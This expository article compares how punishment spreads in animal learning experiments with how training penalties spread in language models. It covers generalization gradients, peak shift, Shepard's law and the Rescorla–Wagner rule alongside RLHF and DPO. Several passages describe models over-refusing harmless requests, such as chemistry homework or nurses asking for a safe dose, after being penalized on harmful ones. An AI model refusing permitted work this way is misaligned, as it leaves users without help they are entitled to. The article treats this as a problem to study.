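# Stimulus generalization in animal learning and the spread of training penalties in language models

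## Punishment in animals and penalties in preference training

Stimulus generalization is the spread of learned behavior from the situation where an animal learned it to similar situations. A pigeon that has earned food by pecking at a green light will also peck at a yellowish-green one, though usually less. The effects of punishment also spread, so an animal punished for one act in one place often behaves differently in other places, and its unpunished behavior may change too.

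Something similar happens in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models partly by penalizing outputs. When people or another model judge an answer to be bad, training makes that answer less probable, but it also changes other answers. A model penalized for explaining how to build a bomb may start to refuse to help with ordinary chemistry homework. Developers would like to predict how far such effects spread. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how far the effects of punishment spread in rats and pigeons, but whether their findings apply to language models depends on what the two kinds of training have in common.

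### A pigeon and a two-colored key

*The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) describes an experiment from the 1950s in which the psychologist Nathan Azrin trained pigeons to peck a small lit disk, called a key, on the wall of a box. Pecks sometimes earned food. Azrin then switched the key between blue and orange every two minutes. Under both colors, pecks continued to earn food at irregular intervals that averaged three minutes, but under orange some pecks also brought an electric shock.

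The color of the key is a stimulus, meaning anything in the surroundings that the animal can detect, and the peck is a response. Food and shock both follow the response, but food is reinforcement because it makes the response more frequent, and the shock is punishment because it makes the response less frequent. The drop in the rate of pecking is called suppression. Pecking also dwindles if the experimenter switches off the feeder and gives no shocks, but psychologists call that extinction. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* distinguishes extinction, in which the response is no longer reinforced, from punishment, in which it is still reinforced but also has an unpleasant consequence.

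This definition of punishment is based on effect, so a shock too weak to slow the pecking doesn't qualify. According to Church, as a shock gets stronger, the animal tends first to detect it without slowing down, then to slow down and recover, then to slow down without fully recovering, and finally to stop. Results varied so much that Church preferred to define punishment by procedure, as an aversive event that depends on a response. Edward Thorndike, an early theorist of learning, had faced the same problem. In 1913 Thorndike held that annoying consequences weaken a response just as satisfying ones strengthen it, but by 1932 he had concluded that annoying consequences weaken it little or not at all.

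Suppose now that the shocks arrive under the orange light whatever the bird does. The bird then learns to fear the color, a process psychologists call Pavlovian fear conditioning. Fear also slows pecking, so it is easy to mistake for punishment. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, distinguish the two by noting that punishment suppresses the response that caused the shock, whereas fear suppresses other rewarded behavior as well. They add that almost every punishment experiment contains some of both, with fear strongest early in training. So when an animal shocked for one act does less of another, the experimenter has to ask whether the punishment spread or the animal was afraid.

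### How a penalty reaches a model's weights

A language model is a network with adjustable numbers, called weights, which can number in the hundreds of billions or more. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by picking one token after another. It first learns to predict text from the web, and preference training comes later. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT.

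Developers first train the model on example answers so that it replies to a question instead of just continuing the text. Then they have it write two or more answers to the same prompt. People, or now often another model, compare the answers and label the better one the chosen response and the other the rejected response.

The next step turns these comparisons into a score. Developers take a copy of the language model and retrain it to output a single number r for any answer. This copy is the reward model. They fit it so that the scores predict the judges' choices by the Bradley-Terry formula:

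P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The scale therefore has no natural zero that separates good answers from bad ones. For a pigeon, by contrast, food and shock are different kinds of event.

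In the last step, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's weights. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of unfavored ones. Developers usually add a term, commonly called the KL penalty, that grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values, regardless of whether the answers are good or bad. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have removed it to let the model explore further.

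Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the stored pairs of responses, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that DPO also needs no new responses during training, which reduces the compute required.

Preference training is now one stage among several. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then went through a further stage in which a program checks whether the model's answers are correct, for example on math problems. That stage also has penalties because it uses the same kind of update.

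A penalty can enter preference training in three ways. The simplest is the "rejected" label in a DPO pair. The update pushes down the probability of that response, and pushes harder when the model currently ranks it above the preferred one.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty comes from comparing an answer's score with an average. Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt and they score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. A common type of update subtracts the average, 0.6, from each score, which leaves +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.4. The update makes the first two answers more probable and the fourth less probable, and it does not directly change the probability of the third. If the other three answers had each scored 0.9, the same update would have made the 0.6 answer less probable, even if no one disliked it.

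Developers also deduct points explicitly, for example from answers that are too long. A deduction affects training only if it lowers some answers' scores more than others'. If all four answers lose 0.2 points, their average also falls by 0.2, and each answer's score relative to the average stays the same. The deduction then doesn't work as a penalty, just as a shock that an animal can't feel doesn't work as a punishment.

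Lambert notes that many of these algorithms assign the same value to every token of an answer. If training penalizes an answer with nine sound steps and one false one, the penalty applies to all ten steps. It therefore spreads within the answer, whether or not it also spreads to similar prompts.

### Other situations and other acts

"Generalization" can mean that the effect of punishment spreads to another situation or to another act, and one can occur without the other. A pigeon shocked for pecking an orange key may also peck less at a yellow key that never brought a shock, which is spread to another situation. If it presses a pedal less often while the orange key is lit, although the pedal never brought a shock, the effect has spread to another act.

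*Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* gives a clear example of punishment suppressing one response more than another. Rats could earn food on two levers, and presses on one of them also led to shock. The rats had no preference before the shocks began. Afterwards they pressed the punished lever less than the other from the first session on, and the difference grew over the following days. A cue that predicted shock also came to suppress their pressing, which is a sign of fear. Because the levers are in different places, a rat may avoid the punished one out of fear of that part of the box. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe a design that avoids this problem, in which the animal can make two responses on a single lever, such as pressing and lifting, and only one is punished.

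For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the situation and the output to the act. Suppose developers penalize a model for telling a user the lethal dose of a painkiller. If it then stops telling nurses the safe dose, the penalty has spread to another situation. If it responds to the original prompt by suggesting a poison line less often or refusing flatly more often, the penalty has spread to other acts. Situation and act are harder to separate here than in the pigeon's box, because every token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next token. The opening words of an answer are an act when the model writes them and part of the situation for the words that follow.

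A trained behavior has already spread to other situations and surprised a leading developer, although the cause was a reward rather than a penalty. OpenAI's *Where the Goblins Came From* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins that grew over several generations of its models. While training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. Mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality as with it. Part of this spread may not be generalization in the psychologist's sense, because developers reuse model outputs as training data, and a tic in those outputs can spread that way.

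### What animal learning would predict

Research on animals suggests five candidate predictions for penalties in language models:

1. Spread falls with similarity: the less a prompt resembles the penalized one, the less the model's behavior on it changes.
2. Contrasting examples narrow the spread: training on a penalized case together with a similar but acceptable case confines the effect.
3. A noticeable cue takes learning from others: if every penalized prompt contains the word "kill", the model learns about the word and little about the intent.
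4. Unpunished acts may fall or rise.
5. Suppression fades when punishment stops.

These predictions vary in quality. The first needs a measure of similarity, which is easy to get for colors of light but hard for prompts. The fourth is currently consistent with any result, and will be useful only if someone can specify when other acts become less frequent and when more frequent.

The fifth prediction has problems for both animals and language models. Punished behavior often returns quickly once the punishment ends, according to Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues, and it can also return when the animal moves to a different place. But severe punishment can stop a response permanently. Church cites a study of ten dogs that received shocks for eating while held in a stock. They quit after an average of 1.7 shocks and did not eat there on any of 60 trials over the next three days. A language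 model's behavior can't recover with time alone, because its weights don't change until someone trains it again. For models, the prediction therefore has to be that an output comes back if developers stop penalizing it and go on training the model on other things.

### Advice from an animal trainer

*Alignment Fine-Tuning* (2025) tries to apply six ideas from operant conditioning, the training of responses through their consequences, to language models. A biologist using the pseudonym foodforthought posted it on December 17, 2025, on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety. The biologist has studied perception and value-based choice for decades, and the post mentions 20 years of training rats and mice. It credits the alignment researcher Alex Turner with suggesting the exercise.

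*A Primer on Operant Conditioning* (2025), a companion piece published the day before the post, uses "negative reinforcement" for consequences that make a behavior less likely. In standard usage, that is punishment, and negative reinforcement makes a behavior more likely by removing or preventing something unpleasant.

Training can also generalize too little. A dog that learned to sit in a class at the park may not sit at home, because it can't tell whether the cue was the word, the park, the trainer or the cookie. The remedy is to vary everything that should not affect the behavior. For models, foodforthought recommends using many kinds of prompts and settings, at unpredictable times, sometimes with feedback and sometimes without, and including some deliberately misleading cues. foodforthought suspects that developers already do much of this and could do more.

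Over-generalization is the fifth item and the one most directly relevant to penalties. A bird that gets sick from a monarch butterfly may afterwards avoid all insects. To prevent this, the trainer should present the cue that ought to produce the response and the nearest related cue that ought not to in the same session, with different consequences for each. This has to happen before the first lesson is too firmly established. After that, the animal also gives the trained response to the related cue, so the trainer gets no chance to reward it for doing something else. The post's only comment on how this applies to models is "This seems self-evident."

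Timing matters in preference training much as it does in animal punishment. Reinforcement learning gets no signal from a prompt when every sampled answer earns the same score, as Lambert explains for problems that a model always or never solves. A model that already refuses every question about chemicals produces no helpful answer to reward. Developers therefore have to include harmless questions about chemicals early in training or supply good answers themselves, which they can do with DPO pairs.

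Two further suggestions address the spread of the penalty within an answer and to other acts. The first is to mark the point where a response went wrong, so that the penalty doesn't fall on the whole response. The second is to show the model a better alternative along with the penalty, perhaps one of its own less probable answers. Animal research gives some support to the second suggestion. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues report that suppression of the punished response is more stable when the animal can still earn a reward with another response.

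The post contains no experiments on models, and its author writes, "I'm not an AI or alignment fine-tuning researcher myself." The author learned about current practice largely by attending a workshop and a conference that year. The short comment thread contained one substantive objection, which was to the first version's assumption that models keep updating their weights in response to individual users after release. A commenter replied that this was currently not true. The author accepted the correction, revised the post throughout and moved the ideas that depended on such updating to the end. Nobody in the thread discussed the advice on generalization.

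## Experiments on how rewarded responding generalizes

The prediction that training effects spread less to less similar stimuli comes mainly from experiments that used food, not shock. Psychologists trained an animal to respond to one stimulus, presented others that differed from it by known amounts, and counted the responses. The counts, plotted against distance from the training stimulus, form a curve called a generalization gradient. Researchers later used the same method to study punishment, so those studies share its weaknesses.

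### Pigeons and colored light

In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published the experiment that most later work copied. They trained four groups of pigeons to peck a key lit by a single wavelength of light. Each group had a different wavelength, either 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometers (nm), which range from green to orange. The pigeons were on a variable-interval schedule, in which the first peck after an unpredictable delay earns food. The delay averaged one minute.

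Crowley (1977), in *Stimulus control of lever-holding responses by rats along a light intensity dimension*, explains that the schedule Guttman and Kalish used produces moderate, steady pecking that persists long after the food stops. They could therefore switch off the feeder, show each bird a series of wavelengths repeatedly in random order, and still collect enough pecks to draw a gradient for a single bird.

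They tested without food because a bird that earned food at a new color would have learned about that color during the test. But as *Attention & Categorization* points out, an animal tested without food may learn that the new stimuli don't lead to the outcome. Showing each animal only one new stimulus keeps the test stimuli from affecting one another, but some of this learning may still occur, and the experiment needs many more animals.

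Each group pecked most at its own training wavelength and less at wavelengths further away. Surprisingly, the slopes of these gradients did not track how well pigeons could tell the colors apart. Guttman and Kalish had looked for this relationship because pigeons tell neighboring wavelengths apart more easily in some parts of the spectrum than in others. If a bird trained at 550 nm pecks at 560 nm because it mistakes one for the other, gradients should be steep where the birds' color vision is sharp and shallow where it is poor.

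### Does the bird see the difference?

Their result bore on a ten-year-old dispute. The physiologist Ivan Pavlov, followed by the learning theorists Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence, held that training on one stimulus also strengthens the response to similar stimuli, by an amount that shrinks as they become less similar. Karl Lashley and Marjorie Wade rejected this account in 1946. According to Collins, in *Generalization and Decision Theory*, a dissertation from the 1970s, they held that the strengthening does not spread, and that the animal responds to a new stimulus because it fails to distinguish it from the old one. In their view, the animal's threshold for noticing a difference varies from moment to moment, so as the difference grows, these failures become rarer and the average response declines.

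Lashley and Wade also predicted that no gradient would appear without discrimination training, whether deliberate or incidental, in which one stimulus signals food and another signals its absence. They suspected that repeated testing might also help create the gradients. Another critic, Gregory Razran, complained in 1949 that the published curves were averages over groups of animals, so perhaps no single animal had ever produced one.

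Guttman and Kalish answered Razran with gradients from individual birds. According to Collins, they also found that the gradients hardly changed shape during long testing without food, so the testing probably did not create them. Their finding about slopes also counts against Lashley and Wade, though it can be no more reliable than the measurements of pigeon color vision it depends on.

The two explanations imply different remedies. An animal that can't tell two stimuli apart has to learn to do so, while one that can but responds to both anyway has to learn that the difference matters.

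Even a smooth gradient from a single animal can be misleading, because it is an average over time. In 1964 Bernard Migler trained rats to press one lever, which turned on a clicking sound, and then a second lever for food. When the clicks were fast, the rat could get food by pressing the second lever immediately. When they were slow, it had to wait at least six seconds before pressing. Migler then played click rates in between, and the average waiting times were also in between, forming a typical smooth gradient. But the individual waits were either one to two seconds or six to seven, and only the proportion of each changed with the click rate.

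Crowley describes a similar result from Wildemann and Holland's experiment with pigeons. Each of five tones corresponded to one of five zones on a panel, and pecks in the right zone earned food. When birds trained only on tones 2 and 4 heard tone 3, about half of their pecks went to zone 2 and half to zone 4, with none in zone 3.

Collins found a similar result for speed in experiments on key pecking. Pigeons pecked less at colors further from the training color because they spent less of the time pecking, while the rhythm of their pecking hardly changed. So an intermediate rate usually means that the animal gives the full response part of the time. A language model's refusal rate is the same kind of average, so a 50% refusal rate on a question doesn't imply that each refusal is partial.

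This evidence is incomplete because experimenters normally recorded only the trained response and had to infer everything else the animal did from long pauses. Crowley's thesis therefore describes a record of the animal's other behavior as important, perhaps essential, for a complete account of a generalization test.

### A tone the birds ignored

Experiments supported Lashley and Wade's prediction about discrimination training better than their theory of confusion. Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison tested the prediction on pigeons in 1960, using sound instead of color. One group pecked for food while a 1,000-hertz tone played throughout training. Jenkins and Harrison then stopped the food and played tones of other pitches. The birds pecked about equally often during all of them, so the gradient was flat.

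A second group heard the same tone only part of the time, and their pecks earned food while it played but not during silence. Their responding showed a clear peak around 1,000 hertz. In experiments that Jenkins and Harrison published in 1962, pecks earned food during a 1,000-hertz tone but not during a 950-hertz tone, and the gradients were even steeper.

Poor hearing does not easily explain the flat gradients, since pigeons in the other groups responded very differently to the same tones. The first group never needed to use the tone, because it was always on and did not signal when food would come. The second group learned that the tone mattered because it alternated with silence, and the birds trained with a contrasting 950-hertz tone learned that the exact pitch mattered.

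Each condition had only a handful of birds. This is less of a concern for telling a flat gradient from a peaked one, because the difference was large enough to show in individual birds. Groups that small are much less useful for estimating how wide a gradient is.

These experiments qualify the prediction that a response spreads less to less similar stimuli. The birds that always heard the tone responded almost equally to every pitch tested, however similar it was to the original. How fast responding falls off depends on which conditions the training contrasted, in line with the second prediction.

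Guttman and Kalish got steep gradients for color without any explicit discrimination training. Lashley and Wade could reply that the training was incidental, since pecks at the unlit wall around the key never produced food and the birds had seen many colors before they entered the box. A bird also has to look at the key to peck it, whereas it can ignore a tone. These explanations are plausible, but they make the prediction hard to refute, because nearly every animal has had some experience in which nearly any stimulus made a difference.

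### Excitation minus inhibition

Contrast with a nearby stimulus can also shift the peak of the gradient. Spence explained this shift in 1937, twenty years before anyone demonstrated it with colored lights.

Spence was trying to explain transposition. When an animal that has learned to choose the larger of two squares is offered that square and an even larger one, it often picks the new square. Some psychologists concluded that the animal had learned a relation, "choose the larger". Spence argued that it need not have. He assumed that reward builds up a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is greatest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar stimuli. Responding without reward builds up an opposing tendency, called inhibition, which is greatest at the unrewarded stimulus and spreads in the same way. In his account, the animal's response to any stimulus depends on excitation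 minus inhibition.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the peak moves. Let a pigeon earn food at 550 nm and none at 560 nm. Give excitation a height of 100 at 550 nm and inhibition a height of 60 at 560 nm, and let both fall off along bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves with a standard deviation of 20 nm. The net tendency to respond at wavelength w is then

net(w) = 100 × exp(−(w − 550)² / 800) − 60 × exp(−(w − 560)² / 800)

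The curve peaks near 542 nm, on the side of the rewarded color away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this displacement peak shift. Because the excitation curve is nearly flat at its top, moving from 550 to 540 nm lowers excitation by only about 12 points. The same move lowers inhibition by about 17 points, since 550 nm already lies on the sloping side of the inhibition curve.

Whether the peak moves depends on the shape of the curves. Suppose instead that both tendencies fall off exponentially from a sharp point, with excitation equal to 100 × exp(−|w − 550| / 20) and inhibition equal to 60 × exp(−|w − 560| / 20). Below 550 nm, every further step of 10 nm now reduces both by about 39%. Excitation is larger, so it loses more points than inhibition, the difference between them shrinks with every step, and the peak stays at 550 nm.

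| Wavelength | Net tendency, bell-shaped curves | Net tendency, pointed curves |
|---|---|---|
| 520 nm | 24 | 14 |
| 530 nm | 41 | 23 |
| 540 nm | 52 | 39 |
| 550 nm (food) | 47 | 64 |
| 560 nm (no food) | 28 | 1 |
| 570 nm | 8 | 0 |

Harley Hanson ran this experiment on pigeons in the 1950s with these two wavelengths. The birds strongly preferred 540 nm, a color that had never earned them food, to 550 nm, which had. *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) reports that their pecking declined sharply at 530 nm and below. If the birds had learned "peck the shorter wavelength", they should have kept pecking at 530 nm and beyond. Hanson also varied the unrewarded wavelength and found a smaller shift when it was further from the rewarded one. Spence's subtraction gives the same result. Moving the inhibition curve in the example from 560 to 590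 nm puts the calculated peak at about 547 nm.

An experiment by Werner Honig and colleagues, which Collins describes, provides independent evidence for the inhibition curve. Pigeons earned food for pecking a white key, but not when a black line crossed it. The experimenters then tilted the line. The pigeons pecked least at the original angle and more as the line turned away from it in either direction, which is an inverted generalization gradient.

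Spence's account correctly predicts the position of the peak but not its height. Subtracting inhibition can only lower the curve, and in the example the highest point falls from 100 to 52. Hanson's birds, however, pecked more at their new peak than birds trained on 550 nm alone. This is called behavioral contrast, a rise in responding to one stimulus when responding to another is no longer rewarded. Collins also cites a 1969 review by Kalish, in which inhibition sometimes seemed to reduce responding most at the rewarded stimulus, although Spence's account predicts the largest reduction at the unrewarded one.

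Herbert Terrace found in 1964 that peak shift also depends on how the animal learns. He taught some pigeons a color discrimination with hardly any pecks at the unrewarded color. He showed them that color dimly and briefly from the very start of training, then gradually made it brighter and showed it for longer. Other pigeons learned the usual way and pecked at the unrewarded color many times before they stopped. Both groups learned to tell the colors apart, but only the second group showed a peak shift.

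If Terrace was right, inhibition comes from responding without reward, and a signal that no food is available is not enough to produce it. The corresponding guess for language models is that penalizing an answer the model often gives disturbs neighboring answers more than penalizing one it almost never gives.

### Shepard's law and what "distance" means

All the curves so far are plotted against wavelength or pitch, which are easy to measure but may not be the right measures of similarity. Violet and red lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people find them more alike than either is to green. A gradient plotted against wavelength, starting from red or violet, would therefore fall toward green and then rise again.

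Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Stanford, proposed a way around this in 1987. The idea, as Shepard (2001), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, presents it, is to work out the distances from the animal's own behavior. Take a set of stimuli, and measure for every pair how often a response learned to one also occurs to the other. A procedure called multidimensional scaling then places the stimuli as points on a map with as few dimensions as possible, such that pairs with more generalization between them always lie closer together. Plotted against distance on such a map, generalization falls off in nearly the same way for many kinds of sights and sounds:

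generalization = exp(−k × distance)

The constant k sets how fast the curve falls. Each equal step of distance removes the same proportion of what is left.

The distances come from the same data that the law describes, but the procedure isn't entirely circular, because it requires only that the order of the distances match the order of the data and doesn't assume any particular curve. The map also has far fewer free numbers than there are data points. In one of Shepard's examples, people judged 14 colors, which form 91 pairs, while a flat map of the colors has only 28 coordinates. The colors fell close to a circle, with violet near red, much as Isaac Newton had arranged them.

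Shepard also applied the method to the data from Guttman and Kalish's pigeons, and a single exponential curve fitted them closely. He saw generalization as a judgment that two things, even if they look different, may be of the same kind and have the same consequences, and "not a failure of discrimination." A bird can easily tell a red apple from a green one and still do well to treat both as food. The gradient therefore need not be steepest around the colors the bird tells apart best, which helps explain the surprising slopes.

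The law can also be derived from the case of an animal that has eaten one berry and found it good. Good berries occupy some region of the map. The animal knows that this region includes the berry it ate, but not how large the region is or where its edges lie. The task is to calculate the chance that a second berry, at distance x from the first, is also in the region.

In one dimension the region is just an interval of some length s, and the calculation is short:

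1. Before the animal eats anything, suppose that intervals may lie anywhere, and that longer ones are less likely according to exp(−s/m), where m is the average length. This is the least committed assumption that has a definite average.
2. A long interval is more likely than a short one to include the first berry. After the first berry, the weight on length s is therefore proportional to s × exp(−s/m).
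3. Of the intervals of length s that include the first berry, a fraction (s − x)/s also includes the second, provided that s is greater than x. Shorter intervals can't include both.
4. Multiply the weight by the fraction, and s cancels, leaving (s − x) × exp(−s/m). Adding this up over all lengths greater than x and dividing by the total weight gives exactly exp(−x/m).

So k is 1/m, and an animal that expects large regions generalizes widely. The result doesn't depend much on the first assumption. Shepard reports that any reasonable choice of probabilities gives an approximately exponential curve, and that any choice with a finite average gives a curve that is steepest at the start and then levels off.

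*Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* tested the law on bees that had learned where to find a reward in relation to a landmark, and found exponential gradients for both distance from the landmark and direction to it. In *A century of generalization*, however, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and concluded that bell-shaped curves usually fit better than exponential ones.

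The peak shift is not quite decisive evidence against Shepard's law, even though pointed curves of equal width produce no shift in Spence's model. Shepard derived the law for an animal that has met one example and knows nothing else, whereas Hanson's pigeons had pecked for many sessions at one color that was rewarded and another that wasn't. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, expect the curve to change as examples accumulate, until it matches the actual chance of the consequence at each point. Even then, the derivation has trouble explaining a peak shift. Every region that the animal still considers possible includes the rewarded stimulus, so no other stimulus can be more likely to bring reward. To produce a shift, the theory needs a further assumption, perhaps that the bird is uncertain exactly which color it saw.

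Responding is usually strongest near the training stimulus, but Ghirlanda and Enquist found one large exception when test stimuli vary in intensity. If the stimuli differ in color or position, total stimulation stays about the same and the gradient peaks near the training stimulus. But responding often keeps rising as stimuli become louder or brighter, and an animal may respond considerably more to a strong new stimulus than to the training stimulus.

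Any prediction about language models borrowed from these experiments depends on a map of the distances between prompts, and that map is its weak point. Two prompts may differ in topic, wording, tone and apparent intent at once, and nobody knows in advance which of those differences a given round of training will make important. Shepard's method could also produce distances between prompts, but only after someone had measured the spread that the distances are supposed to predict. To predict that spread, the distances have to come from another source, such as the network's internal workings.

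### From similarity to a verbal rule

People often don't show a peak shift. When they learn to put a slightly brighter light in one category and a slightly dimmer light in another, they usually become more accurate as the test lights become more extreme. A very bright light looks little like either training light, but it is the easiest case for anyone who has worked out the rule that brighter lights go in the first category. Most animals in comparable experiments instead respond less as the stimuli become more extreme.

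Livesey and McLaren suspected that people also learn by similarity and that the rule hides it. To reveal it, they needed colors so close that people could learn to sort them without being able to say how they differed. In their first experiment, 32 students at the University of Cambridge saw two nearly identical greens, one a little yellower and the other a little bluer, and pressed a left or right key for each. Abstract patterns appeared between the greens so that the students couldn't compare them directly. The students learned poorly. By the last quarter of training, they were correct 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

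The students then sorted 15 hues, ranging from greenish yellow to greenish blue, six times each without feedback. In the first third of the test, they did best with colors three steps beyond the training colors, and their accuracy declined toward the ends of the range, as pigeons' responding does. By the last third, this decline had disappeared and accuracy rose with distance from the training colors, so the students had changed how they generalized even without feedback.

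The first experiment's result is uncertain. Averaged over the whole test, the decline at the extremes was small enough to be due to chance. Thirteen of the 32 students had barely learned the task, and when they were excluded, the pattern looked the same but was no longer statistically significant.

A second experiment, with greens that shaded into blue, is more convincing. Livesey and McLaren tested 102 students, dropped 28 who hadn't learned, and asked the remaining 74 whether they had noticed a difference between the two training colors. Forty-two described it correctly, and their accuracy rose toward the extremes of the color range throughout the test. The other 32, who had noticed nothing or named a difference that wasn't there, showed a peak shift at first and then lost it. The question came after the test, when the range of colors had made the answer fairly obvious, so some of the 42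 may have worked it out late. But that would have made the groups look more alike, so it can't easily explain the clear difference between them.

Students who hadn't noticed the difference found the right rule without feedback, though they could just as easily have settled on the reverse. Livesey and McLaren suggest that these students watched their own responses. Someone who has been pressing left for the bluer squares without knowing why may notice the habit and turn it into a rule.

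The prediction that spread decreases as similarity decreases therefore applies to learners that generalize by similarity. A learner that has found a rule may respond most strongly to cases that look least like the training examples, provided the rule still covers them. Livesey and McLaren chose a range of colors within which the rule worked. If the range had extended to orange and purple, "yellower or bluer" would no longer have been a useful guide, and accuracy should have dropped even among students who followed the rule.

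The two kinds of learner show the same pattern close to the training examples. In the second experiment, the students who had described the difference correctly were more accurate overall, but accuracy in both groups rose over the first steps away from the training colors. Early in the test, the two groups' curves differed in shape only at the far end of the range. A developer who tests a penalized model only on close variants of the penalized prompts could therefore fail to tell a model that avoids similar requests from one that has learned a rule such as "refuse anything about chemicals".

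## Experiments on cues that compete for learning

Guttman and Kalish's pigeons had only the color of the key to learn about. Most situations contain many stimuli, and an animal may learn about some and ignore others. Similarly, a model whose penalized prompts all contain the word "kill" might learn about the word and little about the intent. In experiments with two or more cues, what an animal learns about one cue depends on which others were present and what it already knew about them.

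### Overshadowing and blocking

Ivan Pavlov described the simplest case in the 1920s. After two stimuli together had signaled food, his dogs often salivated to the stronger one when it was presented alone, but hardly at all to the weaker one. Dogs trained with only the weaker stimulus did learn to salivate to it, so it was strong enough for them to notice. Psychologists use the term overshadowing when an animal learns less about a cue because a more noticeable cue was present with it in training.

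In 1976, Nicholas Mackintosh gave rats a shock after a light and a noise that came on together. The noise was loud for some rats and soft for others. He later measured how much the light alone suppressed their responding for rewards. The light suppressed responding less in rats that had heard the loud noise.

Animals with the same training can also learn different things. In 1961 George Reynolds gave two pigeons food for pecking a key when it showed a white triangle on a red background, but not when it showed a white circle on green. Both birds learned this. He then showed them the triangle, the circle and the two colors separately. One bird pecked mostly at red and hardly at the triangle, and the other did the reverse. Two birds are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that good performance in training doesn't reveal which cue an animal is using.

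Leon Kamin found in the late 1960s that earlier learning can prevent an animal from learning about a new cue. His rats first heard a noise before each of 16 shocks. On the next eight trials, a light came on with the noise before the shock. When Kamin then presented the light alone, the rats hardly slowed their lever pressing. Rats that had received only the eight trials with both cues almost stopped pressing, although the light had come before the shock equally often for both groups. On Kamin's scale, where 0.5 means no suppression and 0 means complete suppression, the two groups scored about 0.45 and 0.05.

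In this effect, called blocking, an animal learns less about a cue because another cue already predicted the outcome. Kamin proposed that learning requires surprise, and that rats that heard the noise already expected the shock. When he made the shock stronger as he introduced the light, rats did learn about the light.

Kamin and Mackintosh gave shocks regardless of what the rats were doing, so their experiments measured fear of a signal rather than the effect of punishing a response. Applying their results to punishment requires assuming that cues compete in the same way when the shock depends on what the animal does.

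### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea into a formula. On each trial, every cue that is present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the cue's associative strength, which measures how strongly it predicts the outcome. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that simulates such theories, explains the other terms. The learning rates α and β represent the salience of the cue and of the outcome, which depends on their intensity. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and it is zero when the outcome doesn't occur. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. Earlier formulas compared λ with the strength of each cue separately. Rescorla and Wagner used the sum, so all the cues share one error, and their strengths don't change when their combined prediction is correct.

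In this example, λ is −1 for a punisher, β is 0.5, and a noise with a salience of 0.4 and a light with a salience of 0.1 come on together before each shock. Nothing predicts the first shock, so the error is −1. The noise's associative strength changes by 0.4 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2 and the light's by −0.05. Together they now predict −0.25, so the error on the second trial is −0.75. Each trial removes a quarter of the remaining error, and the noise's strength always changes four times as much as the light's. Their strengths approach −0.8 and −0.2, although either cue trained alone would approach −1.

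| Trials | Noise, trained with light | Light, trained with noise | Light, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| 5 | −0.61 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| 10 | −0.75 | −0.19 | −0.40 |
| 50 | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.92 |

If the noise has already reached −1 by itself when the light first joins it, the error is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, and the light stays at 0 however many shocks follow. If the noise has had less training beforehand, the blocking is partial. For example, if the noise had reached only −0.6, the two cues would divide the remaining −0.4 in the same ratio of four to one, and the light would end at −0.08.

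Earlier learning can also outweigh salience. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* illustrates this with an imaginary squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by a tree's shape, in a season when the tree has no smell. When the smell returns, the squirrel keeps using the shape and learns little about the smell, even though the smell is easier to notice.

When the formula is applied to penalties, violent wording takes the place of the noise and harmful intent takes the place of the light. After long training, a harmful request in mild words would get only a fifth of the full suppression, while a harmless request in violent words would get four-fifths. This is one way harmless requests could come to trigger refusals. These fractions depend entirely on the two saliences, which nobody knows how to determine from a prompt in advance.

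### When cues don't compete

The formula predicts some details incorrectly. In the table, the noise has no effect on learning about the light on the first trial, because nothing has yet reduced the error. But in 1979, Mackintosh and Reese reported overshadowing after a single trial.

Blocking has been hard to reproduce. In *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) reported 15 experiments on rodents, none of which produced it. They argued that researchers don't know enough about when blocking occurs, but did not conclude that it doesn't exist. This is a problem for the field because researchers had come to judge theories of learning by whether they could explain blocking.

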